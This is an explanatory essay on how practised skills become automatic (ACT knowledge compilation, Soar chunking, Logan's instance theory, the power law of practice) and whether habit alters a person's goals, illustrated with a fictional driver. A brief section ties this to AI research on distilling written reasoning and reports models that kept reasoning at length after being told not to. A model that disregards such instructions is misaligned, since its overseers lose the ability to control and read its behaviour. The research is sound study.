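# How Deliberate Skill Becomes Automatic Habit, and Whether It Changes a Person's Goals

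## The question and its basic terms

Skill acquisition is the process by which people come to do quickly, and with little thought, what they once had to work out step by step, such as reading, typing, mental arithmetic or driving. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for it and have tested them mostly on people who practise a task for hours or weeks. A separate line of research, much of it on rats, concerns habit, which is behaviour that continues in a familiar setting whether or not the person or animal still wants its result. Together, these two lines of research raise the question of whether a person who no longer reasons her way to an action still has the purpose she began with, and whether the action still serves it.

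### Learning to drive

Ruth, an imaginary learner, needs to drive to get to a new job across town. Before her first lesson, she studies for a written test. She can soon say what a stop sign requires and which lane to turn from, but she still cannot drive. In *Driver's Education*, a singing teacher's account of his own driving lessons, Manternach (2021) likewise reports that studying for the exam did not teach him how far to turn the wheel at a corner or how hard to press the pedal to hold a steady speed.

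At this point Ruth has declarative knowledge, which consists of facts and instructions that a person can state but must recall and interpret to use. She lacks procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something that a person applies directly, without recalling facts about it. She can still get moving by applying the general ability she already has to follow instructions to the facts about clutches and gears. But she has to hold those facts in mind while she acts on them, so she is slow and talks to herself.

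The standard description of what happens next comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who divided skill learning into three stages in 1964 and set them out again with Michael Posner in 1967. In the cognitive stage, the learner works from instructions or an example and produces a rough version of the behaviour, often while rehearsing the instructions. In *Learning and Memory* (2000), the psychologist John R. Anderson recalls telling himself "Second is directly below first" when he was learning to shift gears. In the associative stage, the learner finds and removes errors, the movements begin to run together, and the self-talk fades. Anderson slowly learned to release the clutch and press the accelerator together without stalling the engine, and he stopped rehearsing where second gear was. In the autonomous stage, the skill keeps getting faster and takes less and less thought. Some people can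 no longer describe what they do. Anderson's wife, who was teaching him, could not remember whether to let up on the accelerator when engaging the clutch, and had to sit in the driver's seat and watch herself do it to find out.

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, matches these stages to the two kinds of knowledge. The learner uses declarative knowledge in the cognitive stage, converts it into procedural knowledge in the associative stage, and uses that procedural knowledge in the autonomous stage. Anderson calls the conversion knowledge compilation.

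Anderson treats the stages as approximate points in a continuous development, and a person is rarely at the same stage for every task. Manternach could already steer and accelerate fairly well when he first came up behind a tractor on the highway, but he needed step-by-step directions again to pass it. Similarly, Ruth may have reached the autonomous stage in changing gears or keeping her lane but not in parallel parking.

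Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) tested novice and experienced drivers in a downtown area that required frequent gear changes. Novices in manual cars were worse at detecting road signs than novices in automatics, but the type of gearbox made no difference among experienced drivers. This fits the idea that changing gears demands attention at first but not after practice, though the study compared different people rather than following the same drivers as they gained experience.

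Charlton and Starkey (2013), in *Driving on familiar roads*, followed twenty-four people who drove the same simulated road repeatedly over three months. The participants rated the drive as taking less mental effort over time. By the fifth and sixth sessions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on "Autopilot"*, they had begun to say that they were "driving without thinking about it" or "zoning out". By the seventh, they were less likely to notice that a building had disappeared or that a traffic sign had changed, in some cases from English to German. Yet they became better at noticing changes that matter for guiding a car, such as missing lane lines, and at spotting a particular type of vehicle they had to look out for.

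This does not make autopilot safe. In another simulator experiment, *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), participants followed a car that braked at random places and pressed a button when they saw pedestrians heading for the road. Familiarity with the route impaired their driving, and the paper suggests mind wandering as the reason. Drivers' minds can also wander for reasons other than practice. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, people drove a simulated commute twice a day for five days. When a tone prompted them to report where their attention was, they answered "mind wandering" 70.10% of the time. The experimenters had deliberately made the road monotonous, and the rate did not change significantly over the five days, so boredom probably explains much of the mind wandering.

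A year later, Ruth sets out for home, replays a phone call as she drives, and arrives remembering little of the journey. The changes described so far are in her errors, self-talk, speed and attention. They do not show whether she wants anything different from what she wanted before.

### Goals, goal-directed actions and habits

A goal is a state of affairs that a person has in mind and wants to bring about. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, draws on a similar definition, "internal representations of desired states". This definition has two parts, representation and desire, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, Ruth can foresee that her commute will burn petrol without wanting it to. *GOALIATH* acknowledges that much of the evidence it reviews shows that people represent the likely outcomes of their actions, but does not cover the role of desire.

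An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it leads to something else, and a final goal is something she wants for its own sake. Ruth wants a full tank because she wants to get to work, and she wants to get to work largely because she wants to be paid. She may want her daughter to be happy for its own sake. Anderson thinks most of what people pursue is instrumental. For example, students want good grades in order to graduate, and they want to graduate for the sake of some higher goal. On his account, a subgoal has no value of its own. A person sets her main goal aside for a while and pursues the subgoal because she believes it will help. If that is right, she should stop pursuing the subgoal when she stops believing it will help. For instance, if Ruth started working from home, she should stop caring whether the tank is full on Sunday night.

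*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must reflect the person's knowledge of what it leads to, and she must choose it because she wants that result at the time. For example, Ruth takes the bridge because it leads home and she wants to be home. If she hears that the bridge is closed, she takes another road, and if her house is full of builders, she stays at work.

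A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, whether or not the person currently wants its outcome. For example, Ruth signals at the corner of her own street even on an evening when she means to drive past it to the chemist. Dolan and Dayan describe a habit as a response that past reward has reinforced and that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* illustrates the difference between habitual and goal-directed action with Tom, who drinks beer after work. If Tom drinks to get drunk, any other drink with the same effect will do, but if he drinks out of habit, his drinking depends more on the setting. Asking whether a substitute would do helps distinguish the two kinds of action, in driving as well as in drinking.

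This sense of "habit" is narrower than the everyday one. In ordinary speech, Ruth has a habit of driving to work because she does it every weekday, but she may be choosing to do it each time to earn her salary. Automatic actions can also serve goals. Ruth's footwork on the clutch is about as automatic as anything she does, and it serves whatever journey she has decided to make. It is therefore a mistake to sort everything automatic under habit and everything deliberate under goals, a dichotomy that *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* calls unjustified and too simple.

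*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that proving someone is acting from habit is harder than defining habit. The usual test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes an action's outcome unwanted and checks whether the person or animal continues the action anyway. If they do, this is taken as evidence of habit, but behaviour can stay the same for other reasons. Ruth may drive towards a closed bridge only because she has not heard that it is closed.

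### Three claims about habit and goals

Dolan and Dayan hold that behaviour starts out goal-directed and can become habitual with extensive experience. It is easy to slide from there to the idea that habit changes what people want. That idea contains at least three different claims:

- (a) The action stops responding to the person's goals.
- (b) The person takes up a goal out of habit: a familiar situation settles which of her goals she pursues, without her comparing it with the others.
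- (c) A means becomes a final goal: she comes to want for its own sake something she used to want only for what it led to.

Suppose that someone sees Ruth's car heading towards her office on a Saturday morning. Any of the three could be the explanation.

She may have set out for the swimming pool. At the junction where the pool is to the left and the office to the right, she turned right, as she has done on several hundred weekdays. This is claim (a) on its own, because the turn no longer depends on her goals but the goals have not changed. She still wants to swim and has no wish to be at the office. If roadworks blocked the way to the office, she would realize her mistake and go back to the junction instead of looking for a detour.

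Or getting into the car with her work bag on the seat may have reminded Ruth of the office, and she decided to go and clear some paperwork without asking herself whether she would rather swim. In that case, claim (b) is true of the drive and claim (a) is false. Ruth has a goal, getting to the office, and her driving responds to it. When she meets the roadworks she finds another route, and if the car breaks down she looks up the bus. She still wants the paperwork out of the way, as she always did, and has not come to want it for its own sake.

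Or Ruth may have come to love the road itself over the years, because it follows the river, and she is out for the drive. She learned to drive to reach a job, but she would now keep driving if the job vanished, which is claim (c). Her driving is still goal-directed, since she checks the weather first, picks the prettier bank of the river, and stays home if she has a headache. She isn't going out of habit either, because at breakfast she considered going to the pool instead and chose the drive.

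Claims (b) and (c) can both be challenged. Someone could argue that (b) is just a higher-level case of (a), because taking up a goal is itself a kind of mental action, and in Ruth's case that action has stopped responding to her wider interests. This objection has some merit, but the claims should be kept apart because they predict different behaviour. A blocked road stops a person who turns at a junction out of habit, whereas a person who has taken up a goal by habit will plan, improvise and get round obstacles to reach it. This makes an ill-chosen goal more serious than a wrong turn.

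The objection to (c) is that Ruth may never have acquired a new final goal. Perhaps she always wanted pleasure for its own sake and has learned that driving by the river gives it to her. In that case driving is still a means, but now to pleasure. We can't tell from the Saturday drive alone. It would help to know whether she would give up the drive for anything equally pleasant, which is the same question that came up with Tom's beer.

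Of the three claims, only (c) implies that a person comes to want something new for its own sake. Under (a) her goals stay the same, and under (b) the only change is in which of them she acts on. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, that is good evidence for (a), but it gives no reason to think that the rat now wants to press the lever for its own sake.

### Why AI researchers ask

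The question also matters to people who study AI. Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers now also train models to give the same answers directly. One method is distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own or another model's outputs. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on school mathematics. It reached about 92% accuracy, compared with 94% when it wrote out its reasoning and 86% without reasoning before the training, and it produced about an eighth as much text as the reasoning version. On graph-colouring puzzles, when the same method was used to remove all the written reasoning, accuracy fell to 12%, below the 29% the model scored before training.

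If a model used to reason in writing about what to aim for and now acts without doing so, its developers will want to know whether it still has the same goal. They also need to check that the model has stopped reasoning in writing. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 freely downloadable models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time.

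## How deliberate steps are compiled into rules

Fitts's stages describe what a learner like Ruth goes through, but not how instructions she had to recite become something she simply does. Anderson proposed a mechanism for this in 1982, detailed enough to run as a computer program called ACT. It is directly relevant to what happens to her goals, because ACT's rules for carrying out a task include goals among their conditions.

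### Following instructions with general rules

ACT works through production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A rule applies only when its conditions match what is in working memory, the small amount of information a person has in mind at one time. Only one goal can be active at a time, but a rule can set a subgoal. In adding a column of figures, for instance, one rule sets the subgoal of adding the next digit, another rule adds it, and attention then returns to the column. When two rules match, the one with the narrower conditions normally takes precedence, which is why an English speaker says "men" despite having a general rule for adding "s". Each rule also has a strength that grows with use, and a strong general rule may apply before a weak exception can stop it.

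Anderson holds that new knowledge always starts out as facts, which the learner applies using general rules she already has. He watched three high school students who had just read a textbook page on writing a reason beside each line of a geometric proof. The page gave no procedure for finding the reasons, but all three were able to start the first exercise. They ran into trouble a few lines later. Two of them thought a rule justified a line if the rule's conclusion matched it, and they never checked the rule's premises.

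Anderson thinks it would be dangerous to turn instructions into rules straight away, even though this might seem more efficient, because a rule controls behaviour directly, whereas a person can examine a fact before acting on it. He imagines a gullible child who hears that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If she stores this as a fact, it does little harm, since she soon finds out that it is false. But if it became a rule, it would mark every goal as achieved as soon as she had it, and she would never try to do anything again.

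The drawback of this caution is that following facts is slow and fills up working memory. One of Anderson's students had to apply the side-angle-side postulate (two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match). The first time, he reread the postulate, looked for each side and angle in turn, and lost track of what he had already worked out. A few problems later, he recognized almost at once that the postulate applied, without reciting it.

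### Dialling Mary's number

Anderson explains the change with two processes, composition and proceduralization. Composition merges rules that fire one after another into a single rule, and proceduralization builds a recalled fact into a rule so that the person no longer has to recall it. His example is a telephone number, Mary's, which is 432-2815. Suppose that Ruth is the caller and that she has two general rules for dialling:

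- Rule 1: If the goal is to dial a number, and D is its first digit, dial D.
- Rule 2: If the goal is to dial a number, and you have just dialled D, and E comes next, dial E.

To ring Mary, Ruth fires rule 1 once and rule 2 six times, and each time she has to recall a digit. Composition merges the first two steps:

- Rule 1+2: If the goal is to dial a number, and D is its first digit, and E comes next, dial D and then E.

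This rule still works for any number, and Ruth still has to recall both digits. Proceduralization then replaces the letters with the digits she recalled and deletes the conditions that called for them:

- Rule 1+2 for Mary: If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3.

When both processes have gone on long enough, one rule is left for the whole job:

- Final rule: If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815.

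| Rules in use | Rule firings per call | Digits recalled per call |
|---|---|---|
| The two general rules | 7 | 7 |
| First two steps merged | 6 | 7 |
| Their digits built in | 6 | 5 |
| Whole number built in | 1 | 0 |

On every call, the final rule therefore saves six firings through composition and seven recalls through proceduralization. This count treats each digit as a separate recall, so someone who remembers the number in two groups would save fewer recalls. The final rule is also less general, since it can dial only Mary's number.

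Ruth keeps her general rules and can use them to ring other people. She may also still remember Mary's number as a fact. Some people can recall a familiar number only by dialling it, and Anderson suspects that they forgot the fact in the ordinary way after they stopped using it.

Goals also determine which steps merge. Anderson proposed that rules merge only when one sets a goal that the other takes up. Otherwise, ACT would merge whatever happened in sequence, and a child who heard the teacher's footsteps between two steps of an addition would acquire a useless rule about footsteps and digits. With this restriction, only the two addition steps merge. Working memory sets another limit, because a merged rule can never fire if it has more conditions than working memory can hold.

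Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, reports that students of LISP, a programming language, improved greatly with a single repetition. They wrote a small program that returns the first item of a list, and then one that returns the second item. The median time to type the program's outline fell from 237 seconds to 96, although the second program was more complex. This fits the theory that people compile deliberate steps into rules, but the students could also have remembered their first program and copied its structure.

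The same report describes an experiment by McKendree and Anderson that is harder to explain that way. In LISP, the function CAR returns the first item of a list and CDR returns everything after the first item. Participants worked out the results of combinations, such as the CAR of the CDR of a list. Some combinations came up three times as often as others, while the single functions came up equally often. Over four days, participants took 6.55 seconds on average for the frequent combinations and 8.61 for the rare ones. The lists were new each time, so remembered answers cannot account for the difference. Participants had apparently learned something about the functions as a pair, as composition predicts.

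In the 1982 theory, learning continues after compilation in a phase Anderson calls tuning. Generalization broadens rules, as when a child who has separate rules for saying "my coat" and "my ball" forms a rule for saying "my" with any object. Discrimination narrows them, as when a child who adds "s" to every verb learns to do so only with a singular subject. Strengthening favours the rules that work. By 1985, Anderson had given up the idea that generalization and discrimination happen automatically. In his experiments, people narrowed a rule successfully only if they could consciously state the restriction, so he now treated them as ordinary problem solving, whose results compilation could then turn into rules.

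### A stricter version

Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, give two reasons: the empirical evidence for it was thin, and the program had too many chances to learn faulty rules, some of which made it loop endlessly or stop too early. The mechanism was also too powerful. Like chunking, the learning mechanism of a rival program called Soar, it could produce a rule that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people generally cannot do however much they practise.

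The replacement is production compilation, which Taatgen and Anderson developed in 2002. It combines composition and proceduralization in one step and allows each rule at most one recall from memory. Suppose someone has to add 1, 2 and 3. Her first rule starts a recall of the sum of the first two numbers. The second uses that sum to start a recall of the total. The third gives the answer. When the first two rules merge, the first recall is removed and its result becomes part of the new rule: "If the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, recall the sum of 3 and that number." Merging this rule with the third gives "If the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6." A rule this specific is useful only for a sum that comes up often, and Taatgen and Lee expect people to learn one for 1, 2 and 3 but not for 9, 3 and 4.

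The mechanism was fitted to a simulated air traffic control task. Participants took planes from a queue, moved them down through three holding levels, and landed them on runways that suited the wind, the weather and the type of plane. The model started with the instructions stored as facts, along with general rules for actions like moving the eyes or pressing a key. At first, to land a plane, it had to recall the instruction to look at the lowest holding level, recall where that level was on the screen, and then look there. After compilation, one rule replaced these three steps: "If you have to land a plane, look at the bottom left of the screen."

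Taatgen and Lee compared five runs of the model with the records of 65 college students over ten trials of ten minutes each. The model's predictions accounted for 97% of the trial-to-trial variation in the average number of planes the students landed (r² = .97) and 87% of the variation in the time taken by separate keystrokes in landing a plane (r² = .87). Taatgen and Lee left all the program's settings at their default values, so the fit did not come from adjusting them.

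Still, a high r² means only that two curves have a similar shape. The model landed more planes than the students in the early trials because it started with an efficient strategy and with the location of everything on the screen already in memory. It was also much slower than the students at moving planes between levels. The fit makes production compilation a plausible account of how people speed up once they know what to do, but the model leaves out much of how they learn what to do.

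### Practice in one direction

If practice produces rules, and each rule works only from its conditions to its action, then people who practise using a piece of knowledge in one way should not get much better at using it in another. LISP is a good place to test this, because a programmer can either read code and work out its result or start from a desired result and write the code. Both depend on the fact that CAR returns the first item of a list, but they need different rules:

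- Reading: If the goal is to work out the CAR of a list, and x is the first item, the answer is x.
- Writing: If the goal is to write code that returns x, and x comes first in its list, use CAR.

McKendree and Anderson's participants practised reading for four days. Their accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and their average time fell from 18.2 seconds to 10.0. Their scores on writing tests of the same material rose only from 71% at the end of the first day to 74% at the end of the fourth. Anderson concluded that there is no transfer at all between different uses of the same knowledge.

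That claim is stronger than the data support. The first writing test came after a day of reading practice, so the 71% already included any help that day's reading gave to writing. The experiment shows only that three more days of reading practice did little to improve writing.

Later studies found the same one-way pattern in a weaker form. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite an experiment by Kessler in which one group practised reading LISP and another practised writing it, and each group was better at what it had practised. Pennington (1995), in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, examined whether knowledge is specific to its use. According to Anderson and colleagues, that study found the asymmetry again but also some transfer in the unpractised direction.

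Their own experiments suggest why. Participants memorized facts such as someone going skydiving on Saturday at 5 p.m. and again on Monday at 4 p.m. Each sport had its own hidden rule. For skydiving, the second session came two days later and one hour earlier. Participants then spent several days working out the second session from the first, or the first from the second, for new dates. An advantage for the practised direction built up gradually. By the last day of the first experiment, participants were 0.39 seconds faster in that direction on rules they had started using in reverse only in the last two days, but no faster on rules they had been using in reverse for longer. In the second experiment, where answers took about eight seconds on average, the corresponding advantage was 0.60 seconds.

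An advantage this small makes sense if people keep the fact as well as the rule. A participant who works out "two days later and one hour earlier" while practising in one direction can also use that fact in the other. Practice therefore adds a fast rule for the practised direction, but people can still reason more slowly from the fact in both.

### Keeping the goal and freezing a belief

The theory implies something specific about what compilation does to goals and beliefs:

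1. The first rule in a sequence has a goal among its conditions, and the compiled rule keeps that condition.
2. The facts that the person recalled along the way become part of the compiled rule, which no longer checks them.
3. So the compiled rule still depends on her having the goal, but it takes the facts to be what they were when she was practising.

Compilation keeps the goal and fixes a belief in the rule, because of how Anderson designed the mechanism. In the 1985 version, proceduralization divides a rule's conditions into the goal and the recalled information, and removes only the recalled information.

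Suppose Mary changes her number after Ruth has rung her a hundred times. Mary tells Ruth the new number, and Ruth can repeat it without hesitation. That evening Ruth dials the old number, 432-2815, and gets a stranger. On Anderson's account, Ruth has stored the new number as a fact, and her general dialling rules could use it, but they would have to fire seven times and recall a digit each time. The compiled rule for the old number fires first and doesn't use the new fact. Ruth wanted to reach Mary all along, and after apologizing to the stranger, she thinks for a moment and dials the new number digit by digit.

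Now suppose that the number stays the same but Ruth falls out with Mary and no longer wants to ring her. The compiled rule should not fire, because it applies only when Ruth has the goal of ringing Mary. But a habit could still start her dialling when she picks up the phone at the usual hour.

The belief built into the rule is not permanent. In the 1982 program, each success adds 0.025 to a rule's strength, and each error removes a fixed proportion of it. After a hundred successful calls, one wrong number would cancel the gain from at least two dozen of them. Anderson calls the exact values somewhat arbitrary, but whatever the values, hearing the new number doesn't weaken the old rule. The rule weakens only when the person dials the old number and reaches a stranger.

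Luchins observed something close to this in the laboratory. He gave people a series of geometry problems that required proving two triangles congruent to show that two angles were equal. He then set a problem with a much simpler proof, based on the fact that opposite angles are equal where two lines cross. People who had done the series kept using triangles, while people who had not were much more likely to find the simple proof. About half a dozen problems are enough to produce this effect. The practised group still aimed to prove the angles equal, and did so, but they no longer compared ways of proving it. Anderson attributes this to composition, which makes the merged rule as specific as the rule for the simple proof, and to recent practice, which makes the merged rule stronger.

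Besides a telephone number, compilation can drop the checks a person makes before acting. Anderson describes a procedure that includes pulling a lever. While a person is still following instructions, she can stop to consider whether pulling it would do any harm in the present situation. Once the procedure is fully compiled, many such checks are gone. He argues that this is a reason for compilation to be gradual, since a person who still partly monitors what she does can notice that a check is missing. But those checks also allow her other goals to influence what she does. The compiled rule still serves its original goal, but it can also fix in place the belief that nothing else is at stake, so she may go on pulling the lever in a situation where it damages something else she cares about.

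Production compilation removes the steps that recall information from memory, but not the need to look at things. In the air traffic task, the wind sometimes changes, and participants have to notice this to choose the right runway. In *Multitasking as Skill Acquisition*, Lee and Taatgen changed the model so that it checked the wind direction in idle moments, such as while it was moving the cursor. Early in training it had no idle moments, because recalling instructions took up nearly all of the time. After practice it did, and it responded to wind changes sooner. This version matched the students' reactions to wind changes much better than a version that checked the wind at a fixed step in the landing procedure. Practice can therefore make people more responsive to facts they can see, even as it makes them less responsive to facts they would have to remember.

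### Goals that disappear

A critic could object to the first premise on the ground that compilation does delete goals. In the child's addition, one step sets the subgoal of adding the digit to the running total, and the next step achieves it. The merged rule goes straight to the result and never sets the subgoal. Anderson's 1985 report gives a formula for this. Take two rules, "if C1, then A1" and "if C2, then A2", that fire in that order. The merged rule is:

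If C1 and (C2 − A1), then (A1 − G) and A2.

Here C2 − A1 stands for the conditions of the second rule that the first rule did not bring about, and G stands for the goals that the first rule set and the second achieved. The formula keeps all of C1, including the goal that started the sequence, and deletes G.

The objection is correct, and the first premise holds only for the goal at the start of a compiled sequence. The deleted goals are instrumental, so losing them does not change what a person wants for its own sake, but it does make her less flexible. As long as Ruth has the subgoal of reaching the bridge, she can look for another way there when her usual street is closed. If she has compiled the whole route into one sequence, she no longer has that subgoal and has to work the route out again with her older, slower rules.

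More seriously, the theory assumes the first premise without establishing it. Anderson acknowledges that the goal structure of his rules is a strong assumption, too abstract to defend directly, and that the evidence for it will have to come from how well the resulting models work. But in the experiments on LISP, air traffic control and the dates of sports sessions, participants were trying to do the task throughout. A rule that starts "if the goal is to dial Mary's number" and one that starts "if it is six o'clock and the phone is in your hand" would produce the same gains in speed as long as Ruth rings Mary at six every day and always wants to.

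The one-way transfer in LISP does not settle whether the rules depend on goals. Reading and writing have different goals, but they also start from different things on the page, so a rule that responded only to what was on the page would also produce one-way transfer. To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter has to remove the goal and keep the situation the same.

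## Chunking, remembered answers and the speed-up with practice

Anderson's compiled rules are one account of what people learn through practice. People may also learn to take in several things as one unit, or they may simply remember their last answer. These accounts differ on how much of the original reasoning remains in a practised action, and therefore on what a person will do when her reasons no longer hold.

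### What chess masters see

A chunk is a set of elements or steps that a person stores as one unit. The classic evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but spend their time on better ones, and that masters can rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, then tried to work out what masters take in during those five seconds.

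They tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner on positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces back on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master's general memory was therefore no better than anyone else's. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, later research found that masters do slightly better on random boards too.

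To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon also had the players copy positions that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon counted a pause of two seconds or more in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk were far more likely to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour and type than pieces on either side of a boundary, which were related only about as often as chance would predict. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as chains of pawns or the pieces around a castled king.

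The master recalled 7.7 chunks on average, the amateur 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. This contradicted the prediction that they would recall equal numbers, which was based on short-term memory holding roughly the same number of chunks for everyone. Chase and Simon suggest that the master may have grouped his chunks into larger patterns, or worked out where some of the pieces ought to be. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that the usual estimate that a master knows 50,000 chunks comes from computer simulations and extrapolation, so it is less certain than it sounds.

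Chunking of this kind affects a player before she starts to reason. A master still wants to win and compares moves, but the patterns she recognizes bring to mind the moves she compares. If this is right, practice can leave a person's goal unchanged and still keep some ways of reaching it from ever coming to mind. The experiment measured memory for positions, though, and Chase and Simon inferred the effect on the choice of moves.

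### Learning from an impasse

Soar, the rival to ACT that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s, applies the idea of chunking to reasoning. As Lee and Taatgen describe it, Soar combines several production rules into one and turns the current goal situation into a new, more specialized rule. Suppose that Ruth's mind works like Soar and that she is driving home:

1. She reaches an impasse. At a junction she can take the bridge or the ring road, and she has no rule for choosing between them.
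2. She sets a subgoal, which is to choose a road.
3. She finds a solution. A board at the junction shows a 20-minute queue on the ring road. She knows that the bridge takes 15 minutes and that the ring road takes 10 when it is clear. Today the ring road will take 30, so she chooses the bridge.
4. She forms a new rule. Soar traces which features of the situation the solution depended on and makes them the rule's conditions: "If the goal is to get home, and the choice is between the bridge and the ring road, and the board shows a 20-minute queue on the ring road, choose the bridge."

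The next time all this is true, the chunk lets Ruth take the bridge without reaching an impasse or working through the choice again. The chunk summarizes what the solution depended on, so it leaves out the song on the radio. It also leaves out the usual driving times, because Ruth supplied those from her own knowledge. It includes the queue, so on an evening when the board is blank she has to think again.

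A summary of this kind can be too general. Suppose Ruth reasoned in part, "There is no sign saying the bridge is closed, so it must be open." If Soar's trace lists only facts that were present, it will omit the missing sign, and the new rule will have no condition about closures. A week later, the board shows the same queue, but there is a sign saying the bridge is closed. The rule still applies, so Ruth heads for the bridge. Her reasoning on the first evening was sound, but the rule left out one of the conditions it depended on. Since the rule also prevents the impasse that would make her reason again, she can repeat the mistake every time the queue returns.

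Chunking preserves bad reasoning as accurately as good reasoning. If the queue on the board was for traffic going the other way, Ruth's new rule contains her misreading. The original Soar never edited or deleted a rule, so it could correct this one only by learning another that overrode it.

### Remembering the answer

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that people can speed up without getting better at the reasoning. On his theory, a person starts with a general method that is slow but works, which he calls an algorithm. Each time she solves a problem, she stores that occasion as a separate memory, or instance, containing her goal, what she was looking at, how she interpreted it and how she responded. When she meets the same problem again with the same goal, she begins retrieving stored answers at the same time as she starts the algorithm, and she gives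 whichever answer comes first. Eventually a remembered answer nearly always comes first, and she may stop using the algorithm. Children learn addition in much this way, counting at first and later remembering that 4 + 3 is 7.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, which adults have not already memorized. A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A, and A + 2 = D is false. Participants practised 80 such equations, 72 times each, over 12 sessions. People new to the task count through the alphabet, and each extra step takes them 400 to 500 milliseconds. By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so the participants had apparently stopped counting. When a thirteenth session used letters from the other half of the alphabet, they slowed down sharply, and each extra step again took about 400 milliseconds.

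If practice had made participants faster at counting, they should have been faster with the new letters too. But remembered answers are not the only possible explanation. A compiled rule for one equation would not help with another either, and Logan accepts that some rival theories also predict learning this specific.

A further experiment tested whether people store a separate memory of each occasion. Participants saw strings of letters up to 16 times each. One group always judged whether a string was a word, while another alternated between judging that and judging whether it could be pronounced. The alternating group speeded up less but was just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared. On some rival theories, practice only strengthens or weakens a single link between a string and a response. Conflicting judgements would then cancel out, and the alternating group would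 have given worse estimates. Logan grants that a theory with both links and separate memories could explain the result, though he considers it more complicated than necessary. The experiment also suggests that a stored answer helps most when a person is answering the same question as when she stored it.

### Why more memories mean a faster answer

In Logan's theory, practice speeds people up by giving them more memories to draw on, not by making any single memory faster. Suppose the time it takes to retrieve a memory, in tenths of a second, is decided by the throw of a die. With one memory, the average is 3.5. With two, the person can use the lower of two throws, which averages 2.5. With three it is 2.0, with four 1.8 and with ten 1.2. Each extra memory adds another chance of a low throw, but it helps less than the one before because the lowest throw so far is harder to beat.

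Practice in general looks like this, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. The power law of practice describes the pattern with a simple formula:

T = B × N^(−a)

T is the time a person takes on trial N, B is her time on the first trial, and a is her rate of learning. If B is 10 seconds and a is 0.4, she takes about 4.0 seconds on trial 10, 1.6 on trial 100 and 0.6 on trial 1,000. Every tenfold increase in practice cuts her time by about 60%. Researchers usually add a constant for the time that practice cannot remove, such as the time to press a key.

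The race between memories can produce this formula. If the chance that one retrieval takes longer than t is S(t), the chance that all N retrievals take longer is S(t)^N. Suppose that S(t) = e^(−(t/m)^k), where m sets the typical retrieval time and a larger k means that the times vary less. Then:

S(t)^N = e^(−N(t/m)^k) = e^(−(t/(m × N^(−1/k)))^k)

So the fastest of N retrievals behaves like a single retrieval whose typical time has shrunk from m to m × N^(−1/k). This is the power law with a = 1/k, and k = 2.5 gives the 0.4 in the example. Since every possible time shrinks by the same factor, the spread of a person's times should shrink at the same rate as their average. Only Logan's theory predicted this, and he found it both in alphabet arithmetic and when people judged whether strings of letters were words.

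Memory can overtake reasoning even if it is slower at the start. Logan simulated races between remembering an answer and working it out with an algorithm, in which a single retrieval was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the algorithm. On average, the algorithm won only 21% of the races after 16 presentations of a problem and 16% after 32.

On the problems that involved adding 5, participants suddenly began to improve faster after about 24 presentations. Several said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. He admits that this sudden change does not fit the strict version of his theory, in which memories build up at a steady rate without any special effort.

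### A law about averages

In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom compared the power law with an exponential curve, T = B × e^(−rN), on 15 sets of data, and the power law fitted better every time. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still save, but on a power curve that share shrinks with practice, as if people were becoming less able to learn.

But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged their data across people. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each learner's data separately in 2000, using 17 data sets, and found that the exponential curve fitted better in most cases.

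Averaging exponential learning curves can produce a power curve. Imagine two learners who can each become 8 seconds faster at a task. One halves her remaining excess time every 10 trials, and the other every 40. In each block of 40 trials, the first therefore loses 94% of her remaining excess and the second loses 50%. Their average excess falls from 8 seconds to 2.25, then to 1.02, then to 0.50, which is a drop of 72%, then 55%, then 51%. The percentage drop shrinks, even though each learner's own rate stays constant, because the fast learner has almost finished improving and nearly all the later gains come from the slow one.

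This matters because Logan's theory, ACT and Soar were all developed on the assumption that a good theory should predict the power law. Newell and Rosenbloom, for instance, explained the law by chunking, arguing that people meet small patterns constantly but large ones rarely, so learning slows as the chunks get larger. If individuals do not follow the power law, predicting it no longer counts in a theory's favour. Logan's theory is the most vulnerable, because its race implies a power curve once memory has taken over.

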